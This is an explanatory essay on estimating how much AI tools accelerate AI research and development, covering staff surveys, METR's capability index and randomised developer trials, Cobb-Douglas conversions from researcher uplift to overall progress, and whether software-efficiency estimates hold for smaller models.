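# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research, and whether effective-compute estimates hold for smaller models

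## What is being measured, and why people disagree

AI research and development is the work of making AI systems more capable, such as devising training methods, collecting data, running experiments and writing code. People used to do nearly all of this work, but the companies that build the most capable models now give a growing share of it to those models, often before releasing them. The computer scientist I. J. Good predicted in 1964 that the first machine more intelligent than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop where some experts saw current practice as the early stage of such a process. Others compared it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages.

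Part of the quarrel is about numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much as they could have without it. In November METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on a capabilities index, a single score fitted to many tests so that models which took different ones can be compared. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a short account of that finding. Yet in July METR had also tried out AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person guiding each step, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a very small language model as fast as possible. There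 METR (2026) called the overall improvements "still modest". (That result belongs to the models of its date. On a related version of the contest a newer model, Fable 5, has closed about 82% of the gap to the human record, as Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* shows.)

These results can all be true because they measure different things. The poll measures people's own estimates of how much they get done. The index measures finished models, so anything that made the models better would make it rise faster, including a larger training budget. The contest tested agents working alone, and METR pointed out that agents that add little by themselves might still help a human contestant a great deal. A researcher whose tools quadruple her output may also spend much of her week waiting for experiments that run no faster than before.

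### Compute, software and their product

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train one model. Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for experiments rather than for a model's final training run. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability and training compute of its time, and a smaller model is one trained with much less compute.

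Software progress is the growth over time in what a given amount of training compute achieves. It comes from better algorithms, data and training methods. Examples include the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer that underlies today's language models, and the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. Many writers call software progress "algorithmic progress", but an essay from the research institute Epoch AI describes that name as a bit of a misnomer because most of the gain may come from better data.

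To put a number on software progress, picture a graph with training compute along the bottom and capability up the side. Training with one fixed method, at larger and larger budgets, traces a rising line. A better method moves the line to the left, so that a model reaches any given height with less compute, and the size of the shift is the gain in efficiency. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

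Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10²⁵ FLOP. This year it uses four times as much, and its methods are three times as efficient. Effective compute has grown twelvefold, so the new model should be about as capable as one trained with last year's methods on 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The efficiency factor is always relative to a baseline, which here is last year's methods. Someone who used 2020 methods as the baseline would report a much larger factor for the same model.

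An outsider with only the new model's test scores might be able to work out the twelvefold gain in effective compute. They could not split it into the factors of four and three, because a model from a developer that had bought twelve times the compute and improved nothing else would have produced the same scores.

### From tools to capability

AI use affects finished models through several steps:

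AI tools → researcher uplift → research speedup → software progress → capability

Companies can observe the use of AI tools directly. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic's staff merged as of May 2026, and that the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures are based on the amount of code, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

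Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done in a given time. Nobody can count what a researcher gets done, so uplift has to be inferred, and one way is to start from the amount of code written. Kwa (2026) assumes that coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and uses standard economics to estimate an uplift of about 2.5 from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. Kwa is a researcher at METR, but the estimate is his own opinion and others there disagree.

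The other way is to ask people, but their answers depend a good deal on the wording of the question. In a survey that METR (2026) reported in May, the median reported change in speed was threefold, but the median reported change in the value of work was only 1.4 to 2 times. Some gap is to be expected, because people with AI take on low-value tasks that they would not have done by hand, and finish them quickly. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt, distinguishes several meanings of a fourfold gain. One is that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Another, which is a far stronger claim, is that the company would be equally happy with no AI and a staff who worked four times as fast. In April 2026, Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's gain in this stronger sense was about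 1.55 times.

Research speedup is the factor by which AI use raises the rate of software progress when research compute stays fixed. It should be smaller than researcher uplift, because testing ideas about training takes chips, and working faster doesn't give researchers more of them. Nobody observes research speedup either, so people calculate it from researcher uplift or from how fast models improve. Greenblatt estimates that if staff truly worked four times as fast, algorithmic progress would be about 2.15 times as fast and AI progress as a whole about 1.75 times as fast. Cotra instead starts from models that improve twice as fast and concludes that Anthropic's researchers may be getting a tenfold uplift, a figure she calls very uncertain.

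Outsiders can estimate software progress by comparing models that reach the same score and measuring how much the training compute falls from year to year. They have few models to compare, and developers often don't publish their compute figures. The error bars on the estimates Epoch AI gathered range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. The essay's best guess, which also covers later stages of training, is around 10 times a year, with an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50 times.

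Capability is easier to measure because anyone with access to a model can test it, though it is still an open question whether an index built from test scores represents general ability. Capability acceleration is the ratio of the current rate of improvement on such a measure to an earlier rate, whatever the cause. METR's twofold figure for Anthropic is an example. Converting it into a research speedup requires subtracting the effect of everything else that made the models better. Researchers also use the improved models as tools, so the last step in the chain affects the first.

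### Obstacles to measurement

The most basic obstacle is that we can't observe the counterfactual. Any statement about what AI added at Anthropic compares the real company with an imagined one where the same people do the same research without AI. A randomised trial can supply the comparison on a small scale by letting developers use AI on some tasks and forbidding it on others. In METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers believed AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20%, which is a good reason to be wary of polls. Kwa writes that by 2026, developers' preference for working with AI ruled out another such trial. Estimates of software progress also lack a counterfactual. Epoch AI notes that we cannot learn from the record of past models how good GPT-4 would have been with ten times the compute and the methods of its day.

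Results also arrive late. A researcher's productive week in March can only improve a model that finishes training later, and the public gets that model later still. METR calls the trend in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading fails once the graph includes the models Anthropic has kept internal. The delay also complicates attribution, because the tools that helped build a model are older, weaker models. Greenblatt argues that if those already sped up the work a lot, the new one should speed it up more.

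Other inputs grew while AI tools were improving. Developers hired people, paid billions for data and bought chips, and Kwa puts the growth in compute at threefold a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the jump at Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, so it could not determine whether Anthropic had found better methods or had simply trained a bigger model than usual. If the model was simply bigger, the pace may drop again once compute returns to its trend.

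People inside the companies know much more, but they mostly cannot publish it. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That motive is reasonable, but readers have to take the most important part on trust. Toner and colleagues found the same problem across the industry, where outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

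Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, also can't register further improvement once models score close to 100%. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in software, models went from low single digits to close to 100% in two years. METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a person would need. Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, near the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. Saturated tests hide acceleration, while developers who tune their models to the tests make progress look faster than it is. It is hard to know which error is larger.

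Better data would help resolve most of the disagreement, though perhaps not all of it. Toner and colleagues report that people with different forecasts also hold different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks the choice of research problems determines how fast research moves can accept that AI hugely speeds up coding and still expect progress to level off.

### From frontier models to smaller ones

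An efficiency estimate from frontier models may not hold for a model trained with a thousandth of the compute. The formula for effective compute treats software efficiency as one factor that applies at every budget, so on the graph the new method's line is assumed to run parallel to the old one. In practice, the gain can vary with scale. In experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Epoch AI describes, replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer cut the training compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The gain became about four times as large over a thirtyfold increase in compute, so any single figure for it needs to be reported with the scale at which it was measured.

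Results from small models may also not hold for large ones. Outsiders can usually afford experiments only on small models, and METR (2026) cautioned in April that training the contest's model, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), probably looks very different from training one with more than 100 billion. Some inventions do carry over to large models. Muon, a training algorithm that a contestant devised for the speedrun, has since been used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

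### Who needs the answers

Forecasters' timelines depend partly on the size of the speedup. Greenblatt wrote that if he came to believe the speedup at Anthropic was truly fourfold, his median estimate of the time until AI can automate coding would fall from four years to perhaps 1.3. He expects that some people at Anthropic would lengthen their timelines if the speedup turned out to be much lower than they think.

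Companies have tied safety rules to these quantities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's automation of research is a plausible cause. Anthropic therefore has to measure any acceleration in capabilities and work out what caused it. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered an earlier set of models, from July 2026. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was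 low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Regulators need to know about smaller models too, because software progress determines how soon a capability spreads beyond the few firms that can pay for a frontier training run. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, reaching the same capability would need only a thousandth of today's compute in three years. The same reduction would take ten years at the low end of Epoch's range, twofold a year, and less than two years at the high end. These figures assume that the efficiency gains hold down to the smaller amount of compute.

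## From faster researchers to faster progress

Comparing a fourfold uplift from a staff survey with a twofold acceleration on a capabilities index requires converting one into the other. Most people who try this use a formula from economics.

### The Cobb-Douglas formula

Economists call a formula that relates inputs to output a production function. The simplest common one for two inputs is the Cobb-Douglas function. For AI research it is:

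rate of software progress = labour^a × (research compute)^(1 − a)

Labour here means the research work that people do with the help of their AI tools. Both inputs start at 1, so the rate of progress also starts at 1. A researcher uplift of four means labour rises to 4. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, represents how much labour matters compared with compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a = 0.55, though he also finds 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible".

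Using this formula requires some strong assumptions. One is that doubling both labour and research compute doubles the rate of progress. Another is that each doubling of labour alone multiplies the rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, however scarce chips become relative to researchers. With enough labour, software could therefore improve arbitrarily fast on the same chips.

Many people doubt that progress can speed up without limit. Economists' more general constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula adds a parameter for how easily one input can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies it to research compute and cognitive labour, with Cobb-Douglas as the intermediate case. If the inputs replace each other less easily than in that case, a fixed stock of chips limits how fast progress can get. An essay with nearly the same title, *Will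 compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculates that estimates from the wider economy would put this limit between about 2 and 100 times the starting speed.

Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas, at least for increases of less than about thirtyfold. The choice of formula matters less when the increase is small. If labour and compute have equal weight, a fourfold rise in labour doubles the rate of progress under Cobb-Douglas and multiplies it by 1.6 under a CES formula with a ceiling of two. A tenfold rise in labour multiplies the rate by 3.2 under Cobb-Douglas and 1.8 under the CES formula.

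### From uplift to capability

Suppose that researcher uplift is fourfold and research compute stays fixed. Then the research speedup is:

4^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 2.1

If the company had also quadrupled its research compute, software progress would be four times as fast. Changes in Anthropic's research compute therefore matter when estimating how much AI sped up its progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes how much of the acceleration came from AI.

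The next step is from software progress to effective compute. It is easy to go wrong here, because "twice as fast" has an unusual meaning for something that grows by multiplication. If effective compute used to grow twelvefold a year, growing twice as fast means growing twelvefold every six months. That is 144-fold a year, not 24-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, the line is simply twice as steep, and the contributions of software and training compute add up. If s is the share of the old growth that came from software, measured on this scale, and training compute keeps growing as before, then:

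acceleration of effective compute = s × research speedup + (1 − s)

If s is one half, a fourfold uplift gives 0.5 × 2.1 + 0.5, or about 1.6. Greenblatt gets a slightly higher figure, 1.75, because he thinks about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms.

Recall the developer whose training compute quadruples in a year while its methods become three times as efficient. A research speedup of 2.1 would turn the threefold efficiency gain into a gain of 3^2.1, or about tenfold. Training compute would still quadruple, so effective compute would grow about fortyfold instead of twelvefold. That sounds like far more than a 1.6-fold acceleration, but on the logarithmic scale it is only about 1.5 times as fast. (It is slightly below 1.6 because software supplied a little less than half of this developer's growth.)

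By the same arithmetic, Greenblatt's own April guess of a 1.55 uplift for Anthropic implies an overall acceleration of about 1.2. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate of about two was well above that, which raises the question of how much uplift a doubling would take.

### From capability back to uplift

Cotra worked backward from METR's figure in November 2026. She first asked how much faster software must improve to double capability growth if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so that software supplies all of the extra growth. If software used to supply half of the growth, it must now improve three times as fast, since 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2. If it used to supply two thirds, 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part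 in it are both uncertain.

She then estimates the labour uplift needed for a given speedup in software research. She assumes labour and research compute are about equally important, so a is 0.5 and the required uplift is the square of the speedup. Squaring 2 and 3 gives her range of 4 to 9.

The table gives the results in both directions for different values of a and the software share. In every case, research compute and the growth of training compute follow their previous trends.

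| Labour exponent a | Research speedup from fourfold uplift | Overall acceleration from fourfold uplift, software share 1/2 | Overall acceleration from fourfold uplift, software share 2/3 | Uplift needed to double overall growth, software share 1/2 | Uplift needed to double overall growth, software share 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 39 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 9.0 | 6.3 |
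| 0.55 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 3.7 |

Errors matter less when estimating the speedup in overall growth from a given uplift than when estimating the uplift needed for a given speedup. The first calculation takes a root, which shrinks errors, while the second raises a number to a power, which magnifies them. Across the whole table, fourfold uplift speeds up overall growth by between 1.3 and 2.1 times, but the uplift needed to double the rate of overall growth ranges from under 4 to almost 40. Most of that range comes from a, which nobody has measured well.

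Errors in the starting figure grow in the same way. Mowshowitz gives METR's interval for the acceleration as roughly 1.3 to 3. If a is 0.5, the low end would require an uplift of 2 to 3, and the high end 16 to 25. An index of finished models alone therefore can't distinguish a modest gain in researchers' productivity from a very large one.

Some of this uncertainty would shrink if Anthropic published its compute figures. If research compute had risen to twice its old trend, Cotra's estimate of 4 to 9 would fall to between 2 and 4.5, because the extra chips would account for part of the faster progress. Faster growth in training compute would also lower the estimate. Her first step also assumes that doubling the pace on METR's index means doubling the growth of effective compute. That holds if a given multiple of effective compute always adds the same number of points to the index.

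Kwa and Greenblatt use the same formula to estimate the uplift needed to double progress, but they measure different kinds of progress. Kwa takes Greenblatt's exponent and finds that an R&D speedup of two, which here means doubling software progress alone, requires an uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt finds that doubling all AI progress, including the part that comes from bigger training runs, requires about 5.3. Kwa applies his 3.5 to Anthropic's safety threshold, but that threshold concerns overall capabilities, so on Greenblatt's assumptions the figure should be 5.3.

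Anthropic's own estimate of the uplift needed to double overall progress was much higher. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company wrote that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. The survey figure at the time was fourfold, which implies an uplift of about 40. Greenblatt was very sceptical. With his constants, an uplift of 40 would make AI progress more than five times as fast. He adds that a doubling would take an uplift of about 8 in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the table, only the least favourable combination (a = 0.3, with software supplying half of the growth) comes close to 40.

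Greenblatt also considers the more innocent possibility that Anthropic meant only that the answers to its survey would have to reach 40, because those answers reflect a general impression rather than any exact notion of uplift. If so, there is no disagreement about the economics, but the fourfold answer shouldn't go into the formula either.

### Why uplift has to keep rising

So far the calculation gives the uplift a company needs to start improving its models twice as fast, but not the uplift it needs to keep up that pace. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain in efficiency takes more work than the one before. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

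Before AI helped much, companies kept up a steady pace of progress by hiring more people and buying more chips every year. A company that moves twice as fast also uses up the easy ideas twice as fast. Its research input therefore has to grow faster than before, but Cotra points out that the human workforce is still growing at about its old rate. AI has to make up the difference, so the uplift must keep rising to maintain the new pace.

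An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a company had to double its research input (labour and compute combined) every year to keep software improving at a constant rate. AI then doubles the rate of software progress, which takes an uplift of 4 if a is 0.5. The company now gets through a year's worth of ideas in six months, so it has to double its research input every six months to maintain the new rate. Hiring and new chips still provide only one doubling a year. For AI to provide the rest, uplift has to rise to 8 after six months and 16 after a year.

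For this reason, Cotra thinks that Anthropic's current uplift, after several months of faster progress, must be above her initial range of 4 to 9. She suggests about 10 but stresses that it could plausibly be much higher or lower. She finds this surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. This agreement is weak evidence because the range she considers plausible is so wide.

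Uplift could rise, because better software also makes better research tools. Forethought, a research organisation, found that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has had to grow. In its model, this means that progress keeps accelerating once AI can do all of AI research, because the gains from better AI researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

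### Ten times the speed or ten times the staff

A tenfold uplift in this sense is more than most people picture. Cotra compares it to a "time warp bubble" in which every researcher at Anthropic lives through ten days for each day that passes outside, so they think, read, type and hold meetings ten times as fast. She warns against imagining each researcher as a team of ten.

Greenblatt calls this serial labour acceleration, and distinguishes it from parallel labour acceleration, which is like having more staff with the same mix of skills and knowledge. Extra staff help less than extra speed. Much research has to happen in sequence, because researchers need to see one result before deciding what to try next, and more colleagues can't do the later steps early. Larger teams also duplicate work and spend more time keeping each other informed. Suppose ten times the staff achieve as much as the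 original staff working about three times as fast. If the pattern continued, a company would need a hundred times the staff to match a tenfold speedup. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

Researchers in a time warp that sped them up tenfold would still have to wait for their experiments. A six-hour training run would feel to them like two and a half days. The formula accounts for this through the exponent on labour, a, so tenfold uplift makes software progress only about three and a half times as fast when a is 0.55.

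### What eight times as much code implies

Cotra's figure for uplift depends on a measurement at the far end of the chain. Kwa started from the near end in July 2026, with the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. He treats a researcher's output as a Cobb-Douglas function of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues:

researcher uplift = (growth in code)^β × (growth in other work)^(1 − β)

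Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median of what people he asks find reasonable, and assumes AI doesn't speed up their other work. Uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on β. Uplift would be 1.9 if coding took only 30% of the time and 4.3 if it took 70%.

Kwa finds that the result hardly depends on whether code can replace other work. If extra code is of little use without more thinking to go with it, researchers would move time away from coding, so producing eight times the code would require each hour of coding to become vastly more productive. In one of Kwa's cases, output per hour of coding rises 23-fold, coding falls to 17% of working time, and the hours this frees for other work keep uplift at 2.75. If code replaces other work easily, researchers would spend 95% of their time coding,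 a 4.2-fold gain per hour would be enough to explain the eightfold rise, and uplift would be 3.07. This stability is partly luck, because the effect of substitution nearly cancels out when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which happens to be close to eightfold.

Kwa's other adjustment has a larger effect. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and low-stakes code is worth less per line. Accounting for this lowers estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7, so his central estimate is about 2.5. But if AI made non-coding work even 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

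This assumes that researchers divide their time to get the most research done. Someone confident that code can't replace much other work could instead take the eightfold rise as evidence that researchers are writing code that isn't worth writing. Kwa accepts that this is possible. Researchers may be writing more code because coding with AI is more fun than it used to be.

Kwa also considers whether each line of code now accomplishes less because AI writes more verbosely. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise in output per person by his central estimate of 1.83 gives a rise of 4.4 times, which implies an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa thinks verbosity explains less of the rise than it might seem to, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per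 person was 2.5 times the old level, and output then grew to 8 times that level by the second quarter of 2026. But he concedes that code could become more bloated as researchers stop reading it.

Some of the new code may also contribute very little. Kwa's colleagues at METR have built tools to visualise how a project's tasks depend on each other, and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check, using code that nobody would have written by hand.

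Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on one metric. He argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to 8. Kwa's simple formula then gives an uplift of only about 1.6. Rush is also less sure whose code the figure covers. Anthropic counts anyone who has written code in the past twelve months as an active contributor, so the average includes people who aren't researchers.

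Rush's objection seems strong enough to leave the twofold claim open, since neither of his discounts is extreme and the claim fails if both apply. But even Kwa's uplift of 2.8 would not mean that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast. With Greenblatt's exponent, that uplift would make software progress about 1.8 times as fast and overall progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that it was "well short" of a doubling. Kwa's uplift also doesn't contradict Cotra's tenfold figure, which describes researchers several months later with stronger internal models.

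Kwa thinks Anthropic could narrow the range with data it already has or could easily collect. If its researchers still spend about half their time coding, code and other work replace each other about as easily as Cobb-Douglas implies. Comparing how many lines people and AI need for the same function would show how much of the eightfold rise is padding.

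## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

Estimating researcher uplift from lines of code requires guessing what the code is worth. It is more direct to ask people how much AI helps them, or to run an experiment that randomly assigns who gets AI and when. Surveys cost far less than experiments. They can also reach people inside the companies whose progress matters most, whereas most participants in experiments so far have worked elsewhere.

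### Asking researchers

In late 2024, forecasters preparing a scenario of future AI progress asked four frontier AI researchers how much AI assistance was multiplying the pace of algorithmic progress. The answer was a factor of about 1.15, which is now out of date because models have improved so much. Judging by other answers, at least two respondents had confused the speedup in their own labour with the speedup in overall progress, a problem that still affects surveys.

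Researchers can easily confuse how much faster they work with how much faster research progresses. With Greenblatt's exponent, researchers who work 15% faster speed up progress by only about 8%, but they may still answer 1.15 when asked about progress. The forecasters used 1.05 for December 2024 in their own scenario, partly to correct for this. The same confusion could lead two Anthropic employees who agree on every fact to answer "four" and "two", because one is thinking of her own output and the other of the company's progress.

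The forecasters had trouble with the baseline too. They asked people to imagine working without any AI from after 2022, but their scenario's baseline included the models of 2023. The difference hardly mattered in 2024, because those early models were little use for research. In 2026 it matters a lot whether "without AI" means working with no AI at all or with last year's models.

By November 2025 the reported gains were much larger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2x among heavy users and a mean above 3x, so some people must have reported very large gains. In April 2026, the Mythos Preview system card reported an uplift of about 4x. Anthropic wrote that it took this figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model.

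In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt objected that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, not even what the question was or how long people spent on it. His impression was that Anthropic employees who had thought about uplift in some detail would put it closer to 1.5 than to 4, if it meant everyone working faster at everything. He would rather survey those employees than a representative sample, because they would know exactly which kind of uplift they were estimating. Their answers would be more precise, but people who think a lot about AI forecasting may also have firm opinions about what the answer should be. Ideally, Greenblatt would like a third party to run standardized surveys across companies.

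Even a precise question can get a true but misleading answer. METR distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and the change in the value of their work. These can differ widely, as in this invented example. Before AI, a researcher spent a 40-hour week on ten analyses of four hours each. AI halves the time an analysis takes. It also lets her build small monitoring tools in an hour each, when each would have taken 20 hours by hand. She now does 15 analyses and builds ten tools a week.

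Her uplift is 2 on the old tasks but 6.5 on her current ones, because this week's work would have taken her 260 hours without AI. She can truthfully report that AI makes her 6.5 times as fast, but if a tool is worth 0.6 of an analysis, the value of her week has risen only 2.1 times, from 10 analyses to 21. Kwa mentions that Tom Cunningham of METR calls the new low-value jobs "Cadillac tasks".

Respondents to METR's May 2026 survey of 349 technical workers reported a larger gain in speed than in value, which fits this pattern. METR gave reasons to doubt that even the gain in value was as large as reported.

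In the same month METR criticised another Anthropic survey, about how employees used Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had cited it in its February 2026 Risk Report to support the claim that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR replied that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was too small and the response options were too coarse. METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the survey. Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative, which would hardly matter in a large survey. Outsiders can't check any of this, because the survey was among the non-public evidence that METR discusses in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

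Coarse options are a particular problem for measuring uplift. If people can only say whether a model could replace a researcher, a model that doubles a researcher's output gets the same "no" as a useless one. METR made a similar criticism of Anthropic's whole argument, which overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. (METR did agree that the risk was very low, but because of its own tests of the model and the lack of any public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.)

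Surveys can err in either direction, depending on the question. Employees asked how much faster they work with AI may give too high a figure, but asking the same employees whether AI could do their job may miss a real speedup.

### Randomising tasks

METR's 2025 trial is the best evidence of how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own speed. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on large, mature open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or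 none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then frontier models.

Earlier experiments in real workplaces counted lines of code or submitted changes, and found gains of 14 to 51%. But AI can raise those counts without raising output, for example by leading people to split one change into several. METR instead measured how long developers took to finish tasks they had described before the coin flip, so longer code didn't count as extra output.

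The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. (In the raw averages the difference was 34%. By the developers' own forecasts, the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the 19% figure corrects for this.)

Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Machine learning experts predicted a 38% cut and economists 39%, even though METR offered to pay both groups for accuracy. The developers were wrong about AI's effect but reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times.

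The developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI but were actually working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. There is no good reason to think that Anthropic's fourfold figure is too high by the same factor, which would reduce it to about 2.7, because the tools, the people and the question were all different.

METR's researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output. They were also idle somewhat more. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had made major changes to clean up its code.

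METR found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and the AI was unreliable. The developers also knew their projects so well that AI had less to add, the projects were large and complicated, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Several of these explanations would not apply to someone starting a small project from scratch, who might have gained a lot from the same tools. Some developers said working with AI took less effort, which might explain why slower work felt faster, but METR found unclear evidence on whether people were accepting slower work because it was easier.

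*Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, estimates what repeated trials might find if AI's effect varies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. The 95% interval runs from tasks taking 55% less time to tasks taking 193% more, and the probability of a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. So the trial could not establish whether AI was slowing down programmers in general, even in early 2025. The finding that the developers overestimated how much AI helped them is firmer. They thought tasks had taken 20% less time with AI, but even at the end of METR's interval most favourable to AI, tasks took 2% longer.

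### When developers won't work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with the newest tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The table compares the results with those of the first trial. The last column converts the change in time into a change in speed.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed with AI relative to speed without |
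|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with no effect. METR (2026) still thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it bases this mainly on conversations with the participants. It calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong with the trial.

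The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who did said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a few tasks like that can hide most of the speedup. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI makes the developer 1.9 times as fast. If the tenth task is left out of the trial, METR measures 18 hours either way and finds no speedup.

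METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It attributes most of the reluctance to higher expectations of AI but thinks the lower pay probably contributed. The two trials therefore differ in more than the date and the tools, which makes the change from a slowdown to an apparent speedup hard to interpret, even among developers who took part in both.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that the coin flip assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly abandoned the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI would look too short. The time with AI was also hard to measure, because developers would start an agent on one task and work on something else while it ran. Counting the whole wait would make AI look slower than it was.

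Most of these problems make the speedup look smaller, so METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. The missing people and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error. But they are also the most relevant to AI companies, whose staff are presumably among the most active users of AI.

People who agree to work without AI may still work differently from how they would have if AI had never existed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of working with AI, people who lost access to it did worse and gave up more often than people who had never used it.

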